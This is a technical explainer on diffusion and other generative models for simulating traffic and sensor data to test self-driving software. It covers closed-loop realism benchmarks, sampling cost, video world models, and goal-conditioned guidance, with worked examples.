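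The large model still scores 0.033 lower with amortised diffusion, which runs in closed loop, than with one-shot generation, but only amortised diffusion can be used to test driving software. It also trails the autoregressive model Trajeglish, which scored 0.735 in closed loop at the same 10 Hz. Jiang and colleagues concede that the best autoregressive models remain ahead. The gap is small for collisions, where the diffusion model's likelihood is 0.917 and Trajeglish's is 0.925, and larger for off-road driving, where they are 0.833 and 0.884.

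Even the score of 0.703 somewhat overstates SceneDiffuser's performance. The model received the times at which each agent was visible in the recording, including future times. A single model also moved both the ego vehicle and the traffic, which Waymo's rules require to be controlled separately.

### The cost of replanning

The computation that diffusion requires limited the testing of Versatile Behavior Diffusion more directly. Huang and colleagues had the model make a new plan every second in the 500 selected scenes, but they had too little computing time to do this for the full benchmark, so there they generated each 8 s future once. Jiang and colleagues therefore list its 2024 score of 0.720 as a run without replanning.

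The benchmark has 44,920 test scenes with 32 rollouts each, so replanning once a second requires about 11.5 million plans. With the full sampler of 50 denoising steps, a plan takes 1.48 s on a high-end consumer graphics card, so one card making the plans one at a time would need about 197 days. Processing many plans in parallel shortens this, but Song and colleagues list heavy computing requirements among the common limitations of generative AI in testing.

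Huang and colleagues argue that their one-shot rollouts still respect the closed-loop rules, because a mask stops the network from using other agents' later movements when it generates an earlier one. But each rollout also includes the model's own prediction of how the ego vehicle will move. If the software under test drives differently, the other agents don't react until the model plans again.

The simplest way to save time is to take fewer denoising steps. The DDIM sampler can take larger steps because it adds no fresh noise between them. With five steps, generating a plan took 0.16 s, the collision rate fell from 2.50% to 2.26%, and the average distance from the recorded path fell from 1.42 m to 1.23 m.

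These improvements come partly from a loss of variety. Huang and colleagues found that additional sampling steps moved the average sample away from the recorded path but brought the best of several samples closer to it, as one would expect if the samples covered more futures. Sampling in a single step often produced only one kind of future for a scene. In a safety test, 32 sensible but nearly identical rollouts are of limited use, so the fastest setting is not necessarily the best.

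### Flow matching and distillation

Flow matching reduces the number of steps by changing the route between noise and data. It replaces the cosine and sine weights with a straight line:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

The network learns the velocity along this line, ε − x. With a recorded value of 1.0 and noise of 0.4, the halfway point is 0.7 and the velocity is −0.6. If the network estimates −0.8, following the line back from 0.7 gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1, as in the earlier example. A solver that moves in straight segments makes no error on a straight route, so it can take long steps. The rectified flow in CNeVA is a version of this method.

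In practice, the network's routes are not perfectly straight, because many training lines cross at any point and the network learns their average velocity. In the cut-in case, with outcomes +1 and −1, the average outcome given pure noise is 0, so the estimated velocity equals z. A single step from t = 1 to t = 0 then gives z − z = 0 for every draw, and every car ends up on the lane marking. Retraining the model on pairs of noise draws and the samples it made from them straightens the routes, because the lines then cross much less.

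Distillation trains a second network, the student, to match the output of the original network, the teacher, in fewer steps. In progressive distillation, which Salimans and Ho introduced along with the v target that SceneDiffuser uses, the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so four rounds reduce 16 steps to one.

A distilled student model can generate a specific future in one step, whereas an ordinary diffusion model limited to one step produces an average of the possible futures. The student avoids this averaging because, when the teacher's sampler adds no fresh noise, each starting noise sample leads to exactly one future. If positive samples lead to a cut-in and negative ones to staying in lane, the student only has to learn that rule. However, it will also miss any type of manoeuvre that the teacher never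 generates.

Using fewer denoising steps would reduce the computation diffusion needs in closed loop, but it would not make successive plans consistent. A one-step version of SceneDiffuser with full re-denoising would need 80 network calls per rollout, fewer than the 96 of the amortised method, but it would still discard its plan every 0.1 s and start again from new noise. That inconsistency contributed to the low score of 0.492 at least as much as any lack of computing power did. A fast sampler is therefore most useful for simulators that replan about once a second, because each plan lasts long enough to be coherent.

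Autoregressive models are faster for now. At SMART's reported speed, an 8 s rollout takes between 0.08 and 0.32 s, while Versatile Behavior Diffusion with five denoising steps and a new plan every second would take about 1.3 s. This comparison is rough because the measurement conditions differed. Autoregressive models also give exact probabilities, whereas a diffusion model's training gives only a bound on them, and a better estimate takes many extra network calls.

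### Generating the road as well

SceneDiffuser needs a map, which limits it to places that someone has recorded. Other diffusion models also generate the road layout, using latent diffusion, which adds and removes noise in a scene that an autoencoder has compressed.

Roads are hard to generate because the number of lanes varies between scenes and the lanes have to connect. *SLEDGE* (2024) handles this with an autoencoder that compresses lanes and agents into separate channels of an image-like grid, then decodes the grid back into lane lines and boxes. A diffusion transformer generates new grids, either producing lanes and agents together or placing agents on existing lanes. Hand-written rules then move the traffic, so diffusion supplies only the starting scene.

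A developer can use SLEDGE to generate scenes with more turns or denser traffic than the recordings contain. The planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, a public competition for driving software, failed more than 40% of the time on hard routes with dense generated traffic. Generated scenes can therefore be much harder than the usual tests, but the failure rate doesn't show how many failures came from weaknesses in the planner rather than oddities in the scenes or the rule-based traffic.

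*Scenario Dreamer* (2025) gives each object and lane centreline its own latent instead of using a grid, and its diffusion model generates the whole set. It therefore needs no latents for the empty ground that fills most of a map image. The autoencoder has a low β, which favours accurate reconstruction, and the diffusion model learns whatever distribution the latents have.

This division of labour addresses the main criticism of each component. The autoencoder no longer has to sacrifice accuracy to keep its latent space tidy, and the diffusion model has far fewer numbers to denoise. However, the decoder still limits which lane shapes the system can produce.

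### A minute of city traffic

*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) extends SceneDiffuser from 8 s scenes to whole trips, in which agents come and go and the ego vehicle reaches traffic lights that the recording never covered. The original Waymo maps cover only the area the car could reach in about 9 s, so the team obtained larger maps with a radius of 1 km around the recorded drive. The model still trains on the short recordings, which contain plenty of arrivals, departures and light changes.

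SceneDiffuser++ adds a second table for traffic lights and gives every cell one more feature, which records whether the ego vehicle's sensors detect the agent or light at that moment. A car enters the simulation when this feature switches on and leaves when it switches off. The feature also switches off when a pedestrian disappears behind a bus and on again when the pedestrian reappears. The agent table has 128 rows, but the model can reuse a row some time after its agent has left, so the number of agents over a trip has no fixed limit.

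Empty cells are difficult for a diffusion model because an undetected agent has no recorded position. Tan and colleagues tried filling the gaps with zeros and training on them, but the sudden jumps made training unstable. Leaving the gaps out of training was no better, since the network then received its own meaningless outputs for those cells during sampling. They settled on filling the gaps with zeros but training only the detection feature in those cells.

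During sampling, the sampler multiplies every estimated value by the estimated probability of detection. For example, a car 40 m ahead has a scaled position of 0.5, so with a detection estimate of 0.6 its position enters the next denoising step as 0.3. As the noise falls, the detection estimate approaches 0 or 1 and the distortion disappears. Rounding the estimate to 0 or 1 at every step improved the collision rate but made the number of agents much less realistic.

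In the main test, a rule-based planner drove the ego vehicle for 60 s while different models ran the traffic. Neither side had access to the other's plans, which removes SceneDiffuser's shortcut of moving everyone with one model. The scores are Jensen-Shannon divergences between simulated and recorded traffic, so lower is better, on a scale that extends beyond the ln 2 of the earlier formula:

| Traffic model | Number of agents | Agents entering | Collision rate | Average speed | Mean of eight measures |
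|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.403 | 0.636 | 0.365 | 0.657 | 0.479 |
| SceneDiffuser | 0.570 | 0.703 | 0.378 | 0.621 | 0.480 |
| SceneDiffuser++ | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.436 | 0.591 | 0.288 |

In minute-long simulations, SceneDiffuser does no better than hand-written rules because it cannot remove agents. Every car has to stay near the ego vehicle throughout, and the cars eventually stop moving. SceneDiffuser++ improves mostly on measures of arrival and departure, which the other two methods could not have matched because neither adds or removes agents.

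SceneDiffuser++'s collision rate is the least realistic of the three, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the time between plans. The model denoises a full plan every 4 s instead of using the amortised method, and between plans it may place a new car on a stretch of road that the planner has just decided to use. When SceneDiffuser++ also drove the ego vehicle, planning every second instead of every 4 s reduced the collision divergence from 0.419 to 0.312. But it also made the number of agents less realistic (0.346 instead of 0.305), because only agents due to appear within the first second of each plan ever entered.

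The 4 s interval is a serious weakness for testing because the simulation is effectively open loop during it. In the cut-in with a time to collision of 3 s, the other car could begin its manoeuvre, and the ego vehicle could brake or fail to brake, before the traffic could respond.

Longer rollouts are also less realistic in some respects. As rollouts lengthened from 30 s to 5 minutes, the divergence rose from 0.253 to 0.402 for the number of agents and from 0.117 to 0.208 for off-road driving, but stayed at about 0.41 for collisions. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline in realism to compounding error.

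## Generating camera and lidar data

SceneDiffuser++ can simulate a minute of city traffic, but it outputs only boxes and traffic-light states. That is enough to test the planner, the module that chooses the ego vehicle's path, because planners usually take a list of detected objects as input.

Perception software needs camera images or data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. An end-to-end driving system, a network that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking, also needs sensor data because it cannot take boxes as input. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2020) add in *SurfelGAN* that boxes leave out cues planners need, such as pedestrians' gestures and blinking lights on vehicles. In the cut-in, for example, boxes would omit any signal from the other car's indicator before it moves sideways.

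Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* that image and video generators lack physical interaction and do not readily support controllable closed-loop simulation. Their system takes camera images as input but outputs the movements and controls of vehicles near the ego vehicle. Their criticism applies more to early image generators than to the latest ones.

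### Repairing a scanned street

SurfelGAN, a Waymo system, starts from a recorded drive. It divides the scene into 20 cm cubes, fits a small disk called a surfel to the lidar points in each cube, and colours the disk from the camera images. It models each vehicle separately, so a developer can move it. A rendering of the disks from a new position has holes and ragged edges, and an adversarial generator turns this rendering into a realistic camera image.

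When a real photograph exists for the same position, training penalizes differences between it and the generated image. For new positions, which have no photograph, a second network converts the generated image back into a rendering, and training penalizes differences from the original rendering. Discriminators score both the generated images and the reconstructed renderings.

Yang and colleagues then ran an existing vehicle detector on the images. Average precision, the score in the table, falls when the detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least a set amount.

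| Images | 50% overlap | 75% overlap | Average over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfel renderings | 52.1% | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| SurfelGAN output | 62.0% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Real photographs | 61.9% | 19.8% | 28.1% |

At the loose threshold, the generated images do as well as real ones. At the stricter threshold they do slightly worse, which suggests that the vehicles are in the right places but have less exact outlines.

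Image quality also falls as the viewpoint moves away from the recorded drive. Yang and colleagues measured this distance by adding the shift in metres to the rotation in radians. The detector scored 57.4% at the loose threshold for distances up to 1, and 48.8% for distances beyond 2. A lane change moves the camera about 3.5 m, so software that chooses a different lane from the recorded driver gets noticeably worse images.

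### Separating theme from content

*DriveGAN* (Kim, Philion and colleagues, 2021), a system from Nvidia, generates camera images without the scan. It takes a camera image and the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate, and outputs the image an eighth of a second later. Repeating this produces a video that follows the driver's actions.

An encoder compresses each image into two latents. The content latent is a grid with a vector for each region of the image. The theme latent is a single vector, which the decoder uses to rescale the values m in each of its layers:

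m′ = α · (m − μ) / σ + γ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those values, and the theme determines α and γ. Because α and γ are the same at every point in the image, the theme can make the whole scene darker or rainier but cannot put a tree on the left, so the content grid has to encode positions. A user can therefore change the weather by sampling a new theme, or remove a tree by resampling one cell of the grid.

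DriveGAN combines a β-VAE loss with a discriminator. Besides the usual trade-off in choosing β, Kim and colleagues found that a low value made it harder to predict the next latent from the current one.

On 160 hours of real driving, DriveGAN scored 518 on a measure of the difference between generated and real video, where lower is better. The runner-up, which used DriveGAN's own latents, scored 592, and the best fully separate system scored 801. To check whether the images matched the controls, the team trained another network to estimate the driver's action from two successive images. Its error was 0.412 on DriveGAN's output and 0.159 on real video, so the generated scene's movement did not always match the steering.

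### Wayve's GAIA models

Wayve, a British self-driving company, started with an autoregressive model. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) takes video, text and the ego vehicle's speed and curvature, and outputs video from one camera. It represents each image as 576 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and a transformer samples the tokens one at a time. At 6.25 images a second, this comes to 3,600 tokens per second of video, compared with two per agent in SMART. A diffusion model then turns the image tokens into video at 25 frames a second.

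Always choosing the most likely token made the video repeat itself, and sampling from the whole vocabulary produced unlikely tokens that made the model's later predictions worse, so Hu and colleagues sampled from the 50 most likely tokens. They could also accurately predict the full model's loss on unseen roads from models 10 to 10,000 times smaller, and concluded that more data and computation would bring further gains. Lower loss may not make the output more realistic, though. SMART's loss also fell predictably with size, but its closed-loop realism hardly improved.

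Wayve switched to latent diffusion in *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the successor to GAIA-1. Its autoencoder compresses 24 frames from about 31 million numbers to about 81,000, and its diffusion model generates these latents in 50 denoising steps. GAIA-2 generates video from up to five cameras, given the ego vehicle's actions, three-dimensional boxes for other road users, the weather, the time of day, the country and features of the road.

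The developer can therefore specify where each car goes. The team checks this by finding the vehicles in the generated video with a separate network and measuring their overlap with the requested boxes. If a box puts a car 15 m ahead but the video shows it at 17 m, the test marks a detector that correctly reports 17 m as wrong. All of GAIA-2's quality measures improved during training, and the validation loss matched human preferences most closely.

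### From a traffic layout to video

Nvidia's systems use the traffic layout as their main input. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws the map and the bounding boxes as they would appear from the front camera, and a diffusion model turns this drawing and a text prompt into video. A second model expands the video to as many as six cameras, and a third generates lidar data. A vision-language model then discards poor clips. One layout can produce many videos, for example with rain, snow or a street on fire. Ren and colleagues report that adding the generated data to real training data improved lane detection, object detection and driving, especially in difficult conditions.

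*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) runs this kind of generator in a closed loop with driving software. The software sends its planned path to a simulator, which updates the scene and draws the new layout. OmniDreams turns the layout, a text prompt and the recent frames into the next block of video, which goes back to the driving software. The method is autoregressive because each block depends on the earlier ones, and diffusion-based because it generates each block in two denoising steps.

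The software's path has to stay fixed during each block, which lasts 8 frames with one camera and 16 with four. At 30 frames a second, that is 0.27 s or 0.53 s, during which the gap in the cut-in shrinks by 1.3 m or 2.7 m.

OmniDreams could in principle take its layout from any of the traffic generators in the previous sections, because they produce the same kind of boxes that it uses. In the published system, however, the agents' paths are fixed in advance, for instance from recordings. The images respond to the ego vehicle, but the other agents do not react to it. This is the same problem that replay has.

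### The Waymo World Model

Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was pre-trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further on driving, and the resulting model generates camera images as well as lidar data for Waymo's own sensors.

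Engineers control it in three ways:

- Driving actions determine where the ego vehicle goes, including along a route that the recorded car never took.
- The scene layout sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Text changes the time of day or the weather, or describes an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

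Waymo says it uses the model to prepare its driving software for events too rare to record at scale, such as a tornado, a wrong-way driver or an elephant. It also uses the model to rerun real situations with a different decision, for instance to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo argues that a fully learned model stays realistic on new routes where reconstructed scenes break down for lack of observations. SurfelGAN's scores away from the recorded viewpoint support this criticism of reconstruction, but Waymo offers only sample videos, not measurements, as evidence for its own model.

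### Objects that change between frames

A box simulator gives each car a fixed size and identity, but a video generator has to keep both consistent from frame to frame. A car that changes shape or colour may confuse software that tracks objects over time.

Hu and colleagues found that decoding each frame separately gave inconsistent video, so GAIA-1 decodes seven frames together and overlaps successive groups. Decoding backwards from the end of the video made objects more stable and reduced flicker on the horizon. GAIA-2 also decodes frames together, but its boxes carry no identities, so the model must infer whether boxes in consecutive frames belong to the same car.

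Errors compound in long generated videos, as they do in traffic models. OmniDreams addresses this much as CAT-K does, by training the model on its own output instead of on clean recordings. Objects still shifted in long videos, so Nvidia continued training with a teacher model that handles longer clips, and reports that this reduced the shifts significantly.

Limited memory can also make objects change appearance. To save time, the one-camera version of OmniDreams attends to only the last 24 frames, or 0.8 s. If a car passes behind a lorry for two seconds, the layout still fixes its position and size, but its colour is no longer in the model's memory, so the car could look different when it reappears.

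### The gap between generated and real data

SurfelGAN's detector scores are the clearest measurement of this gap, and they are encouraging. But a detector could score 62% on both real and generated images while missing different vehicles in each. For a safety test, the detector must miss a generated truck against a bright sky whenever it would miss the real one.

A lidar sensor takes about 0.1 s to complete a turn, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 2.5 m, so the points in one scan are measured from different positions. Ren and colleagues found that ignoring the sensor's exact timing and beam angles left false points in the data, so they modelled both to remove these points.

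Wayve makes the strongest claim that the gap is closing. It says that tests in its latest model closely mirror real driving results, and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. James (2025) reports these claims in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, but gives no underlying figures. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation, so the matter is not settled even for Wayve. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical uses.

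There is better evidence that generated data helps in training. Adding SurfelGAN images raised a vehicle detector's score on real photographs from 21.9% to 25.4%. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still treats as open whether photorealistic generation improves planning or mainly supplies extra data. In a preliminary result, a driving model that Nvidia developed from OmniDreams collided in 4.2% of cases, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model with about five times as many parameters. This suggests that a network learns something useful about driving when it learns to generate video, but it does not show that software that passes a test in generated video will also pass on the road.

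### The cost of a simulated minute

GAIA-1 could not run in real time in 2023. OmniDreams can, largely because it needs only two denoising steps and a short memory. Its reported speeds on Nvidia's GB300 processors translate into these costs for a minute of video at 30 frames a second:

| Set-up | Waiting time | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, one processor | 27 s | 27 s |
| Four cameras, one processor | 145 s | 145 s |
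| Four cameras, 16 processors | 17 s | 272 s |

Running the four-camera version on sixteen processors makes it fast enough for a real-time loop but nearly doubles the total computation. These figures exclude the driving software and the transfer of images.

Simulating traffic as boxes still takes far less computation than generating sensor data. At SMART's reported speed, a minute of traffic takes between 0.6 and 2.4 s, though on different hardware. Generating four-camera video for every rollout in Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark would occupy one GB300 for about 320 days. A developer can reduce the computation by running most tests with boxes and generating sensor data only for the scenarios in which perception might matter. An end-to-end system needs images in every test, so its developer can't save computation this way.

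## Steering a scenario: conditioning on context and on goals

Whether a generator outputs boxes or video, a developer usually wants a particular situation from it, such as a cut-in with a short gap on a certain stretch of motorway. Context conditioning gives the generator facts that hold before the scenario begins, such as the road and the past second of traffic, while goal conditioning requests a property of the finished scenario, such as the short gap. The difference matters for testing because conditioning on a goal changes how often each kind of event appears in the output.

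### Two conditional distributions

In context conditioning, the model draws a scenario x from p(x | c), where c now stands only for the known facts. The samples show what usually happens on this map after this history, in the usual proportions, to the extent that the model has learned them. Goal conditioning adds a goal g:

p(x | c, g) = p(x | c) · p(g | x) / p(g | c)

This follows from Bayes' rule when the goal depends only on the scenario itself. The factor p(g | x) measures how well scenario x meets the goal. The denominator p(g | c) is the same for every x, so it only rescales the result. Goal conditioning therefore shifts the usual distribution towards scenarios with the requested property.

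Suppose that on this road the car in the next lane stays there in 90% of rollouts, cuts in with a gap of at least 10 m in 9%, and cuts in with a shorter gap in 1%. If the goal is a cut-in, p(g | x) is 1 for every cut-in and 0 otherwise, and p(g | c) is 0.10. Every sample from the tilted distribution is then a cut-in, compared with one in ten without the goal, but the ratio of long gaps to short ones is still 9 to 1.

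Frequencies in a tilted sample therefore no longer reflect real driving. If short-gap cut-ins occur 1% of the time in this situation, and the software under test crashes in 20% of them and never otherwise, its crash rate in this situation is 0.2%. Converting the 20% to 0.2% requires p(g | c), here 1%, which steering a model does not provide.

Conditioning on context preserves how often behaviours occur within each context, but not how often the contexts themselves occur. A developer who simulates only junctions at night gets ordinary behaviour for those junctions, even though no real driver drives only through such places.

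The same quantity can be context in one task and a goal in another. In a rollout, the number of vehicles is context because it is a fact about the initial scene. In scene initialisation, the model has yet to create the scene, so a request for 40 vehicles is a goal.

Most steerable generators use both kinds of condition, which makes them hard to classify. Song and colleagues sort diffusion models for ordinary scenarios under one heading or the other. They file CTG, the simulator that Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, under context conditioning, although their own description of it includes rules that the user supplies. They file RADE under goal conditioning because the user chooses a risk level, but RADE also starts from the vehicles' current states. For safety-critical scenarios, the same survey has a combined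 category. It is more informative to ask where the goal enters:

| System | Context | Goal | Where the goal enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario Diffusion | map | number, positions and speeds of agents | input during training |
| RADE | current vehicle states | risk level | input during training |
| ProSim | map and past motion | prompt for an agent | input during training |
| CTG | map and past motion | formal rules, such as a speed limit | gradient during sampling |
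| CTG++ | map and past motion | a written request | gradient during sampling |
| SceneControl | map | region, speed and size of agents | constraints during sampling |
| SceneDiffuser | map and traffic lights | permitted ranges, no overlaps | correction at every denoising step |

### Goals as training inputs

The most direct method is to label every recording with the property to be controlled and give the network this label as an extra input. The network then learns p(x | c, g) directly, and generation takes no longer than it would without the label.

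Scenario Diffusion gives its diffusion model an overhead image of the map and a set of tokens that describe, for example, a vehicle's position and speed or the number of agents, according to Song and colleagues. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, adds vehicle size to the properties a user can set. Zhou and colleagues note that the model generates the agents' positions, headings and paths together. A developer could therefore specify one slow car just ahead in the next lane and let the model fill in the surrounding traffic.

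RADE generates the paths of several vehicles together for a given risk level. It then aligns each predicted movement with an entry in a library of recorded movements, so that even high-risk scenarios contain only motion that a car could perform.

This method only works for properties that someone labelled before training. To use a new property, an engineer has to label the data again and retrain the model. Rare properties are also hard to learn. If one recording in a thousand contains a gap below 8 m, a dataset of 100,000 recordings has only 100 examples, spread over many kinds of road.

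Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a label that the network has learned. CNeVA, the simulator with four behaviour labels per agent, uses it. In a fifth of the training examples the network receives no labels, so it can later estimate the motion both with a label and without one. The sampler combines the two estimates:

v = (1 + w) · v(with label) − w · v(without label)

Suppose the network's estimate implies a gap of 13 m with the label "short gap" and 15 m without it. With w = 1.5, the combined estimate is 2.5 × 13 − 1.5 × 15 = 10 m, shorter than either. By Bayes' rule, combining the estimates this way roughly raises p(g | x) to the power 1 + w.

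Lu and colleagues found that setting w to 1.5 more than doubled the response to the safety and speed labels. Raising a label from one to five standard deviations above average helped less. The response to the speed label rose by only 73%, and the response to the label for keeping to the road fell by about a third. Steering for speed also increased the share of agents standing still by 4.6 percentage points instead of 2.1.

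### Guidance during sampling

Guidance in its more common form needs no labels at all. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and differentiating with respect to x gives

∇ ln p(x | c, g) = ∇ ln p(x | c) + ∇ ln p(g | x)

The term p(g | c) disappears because it does not depend on x. A trained diffusion model in effect already provides the gradient of ln p(x | c), so the developer only has to write a formula for how well a scenario meets the goal. CTG sets p(g | x) to exp(r), where r is a score for meeting the goal, so the gradient to add is that of r.

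In the cut-in, let the goal be a gap of 8 m when the car enters the ego vehicle's lane, and let the current estimate, partway through denoising, be 15 m. With the squared error as the loss (the negative of r),

J = (15 − 8)² = 49 and dJ/dgap = 2 · (15 − 8) = 14

With a step size of 0.1, the sampler shortens the gap by 1.4 m, to 13.6 m. If nothing else affected the gap, each further step would remove a fifth of the remaining error, and 16 steps would end at about 8.2 m. But between guidance steps the network re-estimates the scene and moves it back towards usual driving. If it closes a tenth of the distance to 15 m each time, the gap settles at 10 m, where the two effects cancel out. With a step size of 0.3 the gap would settle at 8.4 m, but guidance would push the scene harder away from usual driving.

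CTG applies this correction to the car's acceleration and turning rate, which a vehicle model converts into a path, as in Versatile Behavior Diffusion. If the car enters the lane in 2 s, each 1 m/s² of constant acceleration changes the gap by ½ · 2² = 2 m. The gradient with respect to acceleration is therefore 28, and a step size of 0.025 lowers the acceleration by 0.7 m/s², which again shortens the gap by 1.4 m. CTG also limits how far guidance can move the controls in one denoising step, and tightens this limit as the noise decreases.

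Zhou and colleagues warn that diffusion scenarios can look plausible but be dynamically inconsistent unless they satisfy physical constraints. CTG's results support this. Removing the vehicle model raised the deviation from recorded accelerations from 0.36 to more than 3.3, and the share of agents that crashed or left the road from 16% to at least 61%.

### Rules in temporal logic

CTG users write goals in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. A speed limit becomes "the speed is always below the limit", and a destination becomes "the car is eventually within a set distance of this point". Each formula has a robustness, a number that measures how clearly a path satisfies or violates it. For an "always" formula, the robustness is the worst margin over time, and for an "eventually" formula, it is the best.

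A car that drives at 23, 24 and then 27 m/s under a limit of 25 m/s has margins of 2, 1 and −2. The robustness is the smallest margin, −2, so the car breaks the rule. Another car is 12, 4 and then 9 m from its destination, with a tolerance of 5 m, which gives margins of −7, 1 and −4. Here the robustness is the largest margin, 1, so the car has arrived. CTG uses the robustness as the score r. Users can also combine formulas, for instance to require that any car entering a stop-sign area stands still there for a certain time.

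Zhong and colleagues tested CTG on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in two cities. Every simulation lasted 20 s, with a new plan every half second. The realism deviation measures how much the accelerations and jerks of simulated cars differ from those of recorded cars, so lower is better. An agent fails if it collides or leaves the road. Without guidance, the realism deviation was 0.396 and 30.1% of agents failed. The violation scores have different units in each row.

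| Goal | Violation, unguided | Violation, guided | Realism deviation, guided | Agents that fail, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a speed limit | 1.380 | 0.019 | 0.359 | 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 | 0.150 | 0.855 | 17.9% |
| Avoid collisions | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.569 | 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 | 0.341 | 0.501 | 45.5% |
| Reach a given point | 7.052 | 1.943 | 0.564 | 38.7% |

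In CTG, speed-limit guidance nearly eliminated violations and also made the traffic safer and slightly more realistic. However, the published figures do not rule out that some of the steered cars stopped or slowed down unnecessarily, since a stationary car never breaks a speed limit and the realism measure does not include speed. An early version of CNeVA had a more severe form of this problem, raising its speed score by making most of the steered agents stand still.

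Guidance barely helped agents stay on the road, and the share of agents that failed rose by half. Perhaps cars that steered back onto the road got in the way of others.

CTG generates several guided samples and keeps the one that best satisfies the rule. For the speed limit, choosing the best of several unguided samples lowered the violation only from 1.380 to 1.327, while guidance alone lowered it to 0.039. Selection should help little when the goal is uncommon. If a property occurs in 1% of ordinary rollouts, 20 rollouts have only an 18% chance of including it at least once.

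Stronger guidance, with three gradient steps per denoising step instead of one, reduced the speed-limit violation from 0.019 to 0.016 but raised the realism deviation from 0.36 to 0.46 and the failure rate from 16% to 20%.

### Unusual and conflicting goals

A goal can lie outside the recorded data. If p(x | c) is zero for every scenario that meets the goal, the tilted distribution does not exist. A trained network never returns exactly zero, so the sampler still produces output, but the network's corrections become unreliable because the scenes are unlike any it trained on.

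Most of CTG's tests avoided this problem because Zhong and colleagues took the goal values from the recordings, to rule out requests such as a destination off the road. Each car's destination was its own recorded position after 15 s, and the speed limit was a speed that a quarter of the scene's moving cars exceeded. The request for half the recorded speed went furthest from the data and reduced realism the most. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a car at half speed also accelerates differently from the recorded one.

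Two goals can also conflict. Suppose a car should drive at 25 m/s and reach a point 300 m ahead in 10 s, which takes 30 m/s. If the loss is the sum of the squared speed errors, guidance leads to 27.5 m/s. The car is then 2.5 m/s too fast and 25 m short of the point after 10 s, so it meets neither goal.

CTG handled pairs of rules well. Guiding it toward both a destination and a target speed reduced destination violations from 3.868 to 1.205 and speed violations from 2.202 to 0.231, but raised the realism deviation from 0.396 to 0.738. Both goals came from the same recorded drive, so the recorded driver had already met them together. The experiment therefore tested whether guidance can follow two compatible goals, which is easier than resolving a conflict between them.

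### A language model that writes the loss

Temporal logic is awkward for people without training in it. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion*, replaced it with ordinary language. In their system, CTG++, the user types a request such as "vehicle A should always keep within 10-30m from vehicle B". The language model GPT-4 receives this request along with a few helper functions for handling coordinates and some example requests with matching code. It returns a loss function as code, and the gradient of this loss guides the diffusion model.

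The intermediate step was necessary because no large collection of driving scenarios with written descriptions existed to train on. It also means each model does a task it was trained on, with GPT-4 writing code and the diffusion model generating driving behavior.

CTG++ also generates all vehicles together, whereas CTG denoises each one separately and links them only through the guidance. For the request above, both systems kept the distance perfectly, but 34.3% of agents failed in CTG and 17.3% in CTG++. For a destination combined with a target speed, the two systems missed their goals by nearly the same amounts, and the failure rate was 11.8% in CTG and 10.1% in CTG++. Joint generation seems to reduce the failures that accompany steering more than it improves how closely vehicles meet their goals.

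An ambiguous sentence can lead to ambiguous code. Cars 20 m ahead of vehicle B and 20 m behind it both satisfy the example request, although the user probably wanted a following car. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the generated code can have the wrong meaning and that CTG++ has no automatic check for this. CTG++ also does not support complex requests that depend heavily on the map. *Controllable Traffic Simulation through LLM-Guided Hierarchical Reasoning and Refinement* (2024) describes a partial remedy, in which a second stage uses the coordinates of a failed attempt to refine the loss.

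Speed is also a limitation, since CTG++ takes about a minute to generate a 10 s scenario. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), guidance can slow sampling further if its gradient has to pass back through the denoising process. The paper's system needs fewer denoising steps because it starts from a proposed path instead of pure noise.

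### Regions and hard limits

A developer often cares more about a range than an exact value. SceneControl, a diffusion model for scene initialisation, accepts such constraints. Song and colleagues describe how the user can restrict agents to a region of the map or limit their speed and size, while a separate network encodes the lanes. Inside the permitted region, p(g | x) is constant, so the usual distribution still determines where a car goes.

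Jiang and colleagues point out that guidance towards such a region needs a differentiable loss and cannot guarantee that the result satisfies the constraint. Overwriting cells of SceneDiffuser's scene table with fixed values guarantees those values, but cannot express a range. The team therefore introduced generalized hard constraints. At every denoising step, the sampler corrects the estimated clean scene to satisfy the constraint, then mixes in noise as usual.

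If the limit on the gap is 8 m and the network estimates 15 m, the sampler sets the gap to 8 m. The network's next estimate may be 11 m, because 8 m is unusual, and the sampler resets it to 8 m. The network also adjusts the other values to fit. This works only if the correction changes a large part of the scene. When the correction moved a single point of a path, the model tended to undo it at the next step, so a good constraint shifts the agent's whole path.

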